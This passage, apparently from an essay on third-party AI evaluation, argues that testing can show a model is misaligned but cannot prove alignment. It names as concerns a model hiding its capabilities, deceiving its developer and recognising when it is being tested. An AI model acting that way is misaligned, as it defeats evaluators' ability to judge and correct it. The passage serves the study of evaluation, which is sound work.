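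Specialists are stronger in the middle rows, but their conclusions there still warrant only limited assurance, because a better evaluator might succeed where they failed. This could change if researchers find a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

Neither kind of evaluator can support the last claim, because nobody has a settled method for showing that a model is aligned, and even thousands of clean tests would not be enough. Evaluators can be much more confident that a model isn't fully aligned, since one well-documented case of it deceiving its developer would show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly notes that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

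If Faculty finds nothing wrong with Claude's alignment, it could write that it gave a named version of Claude a stated number of opportunities to deceive its developer and saw no deception. It should add how often Claude seemed to recognise the test. It shouldn't write that Claude is aligned, or even "likely to be safe".
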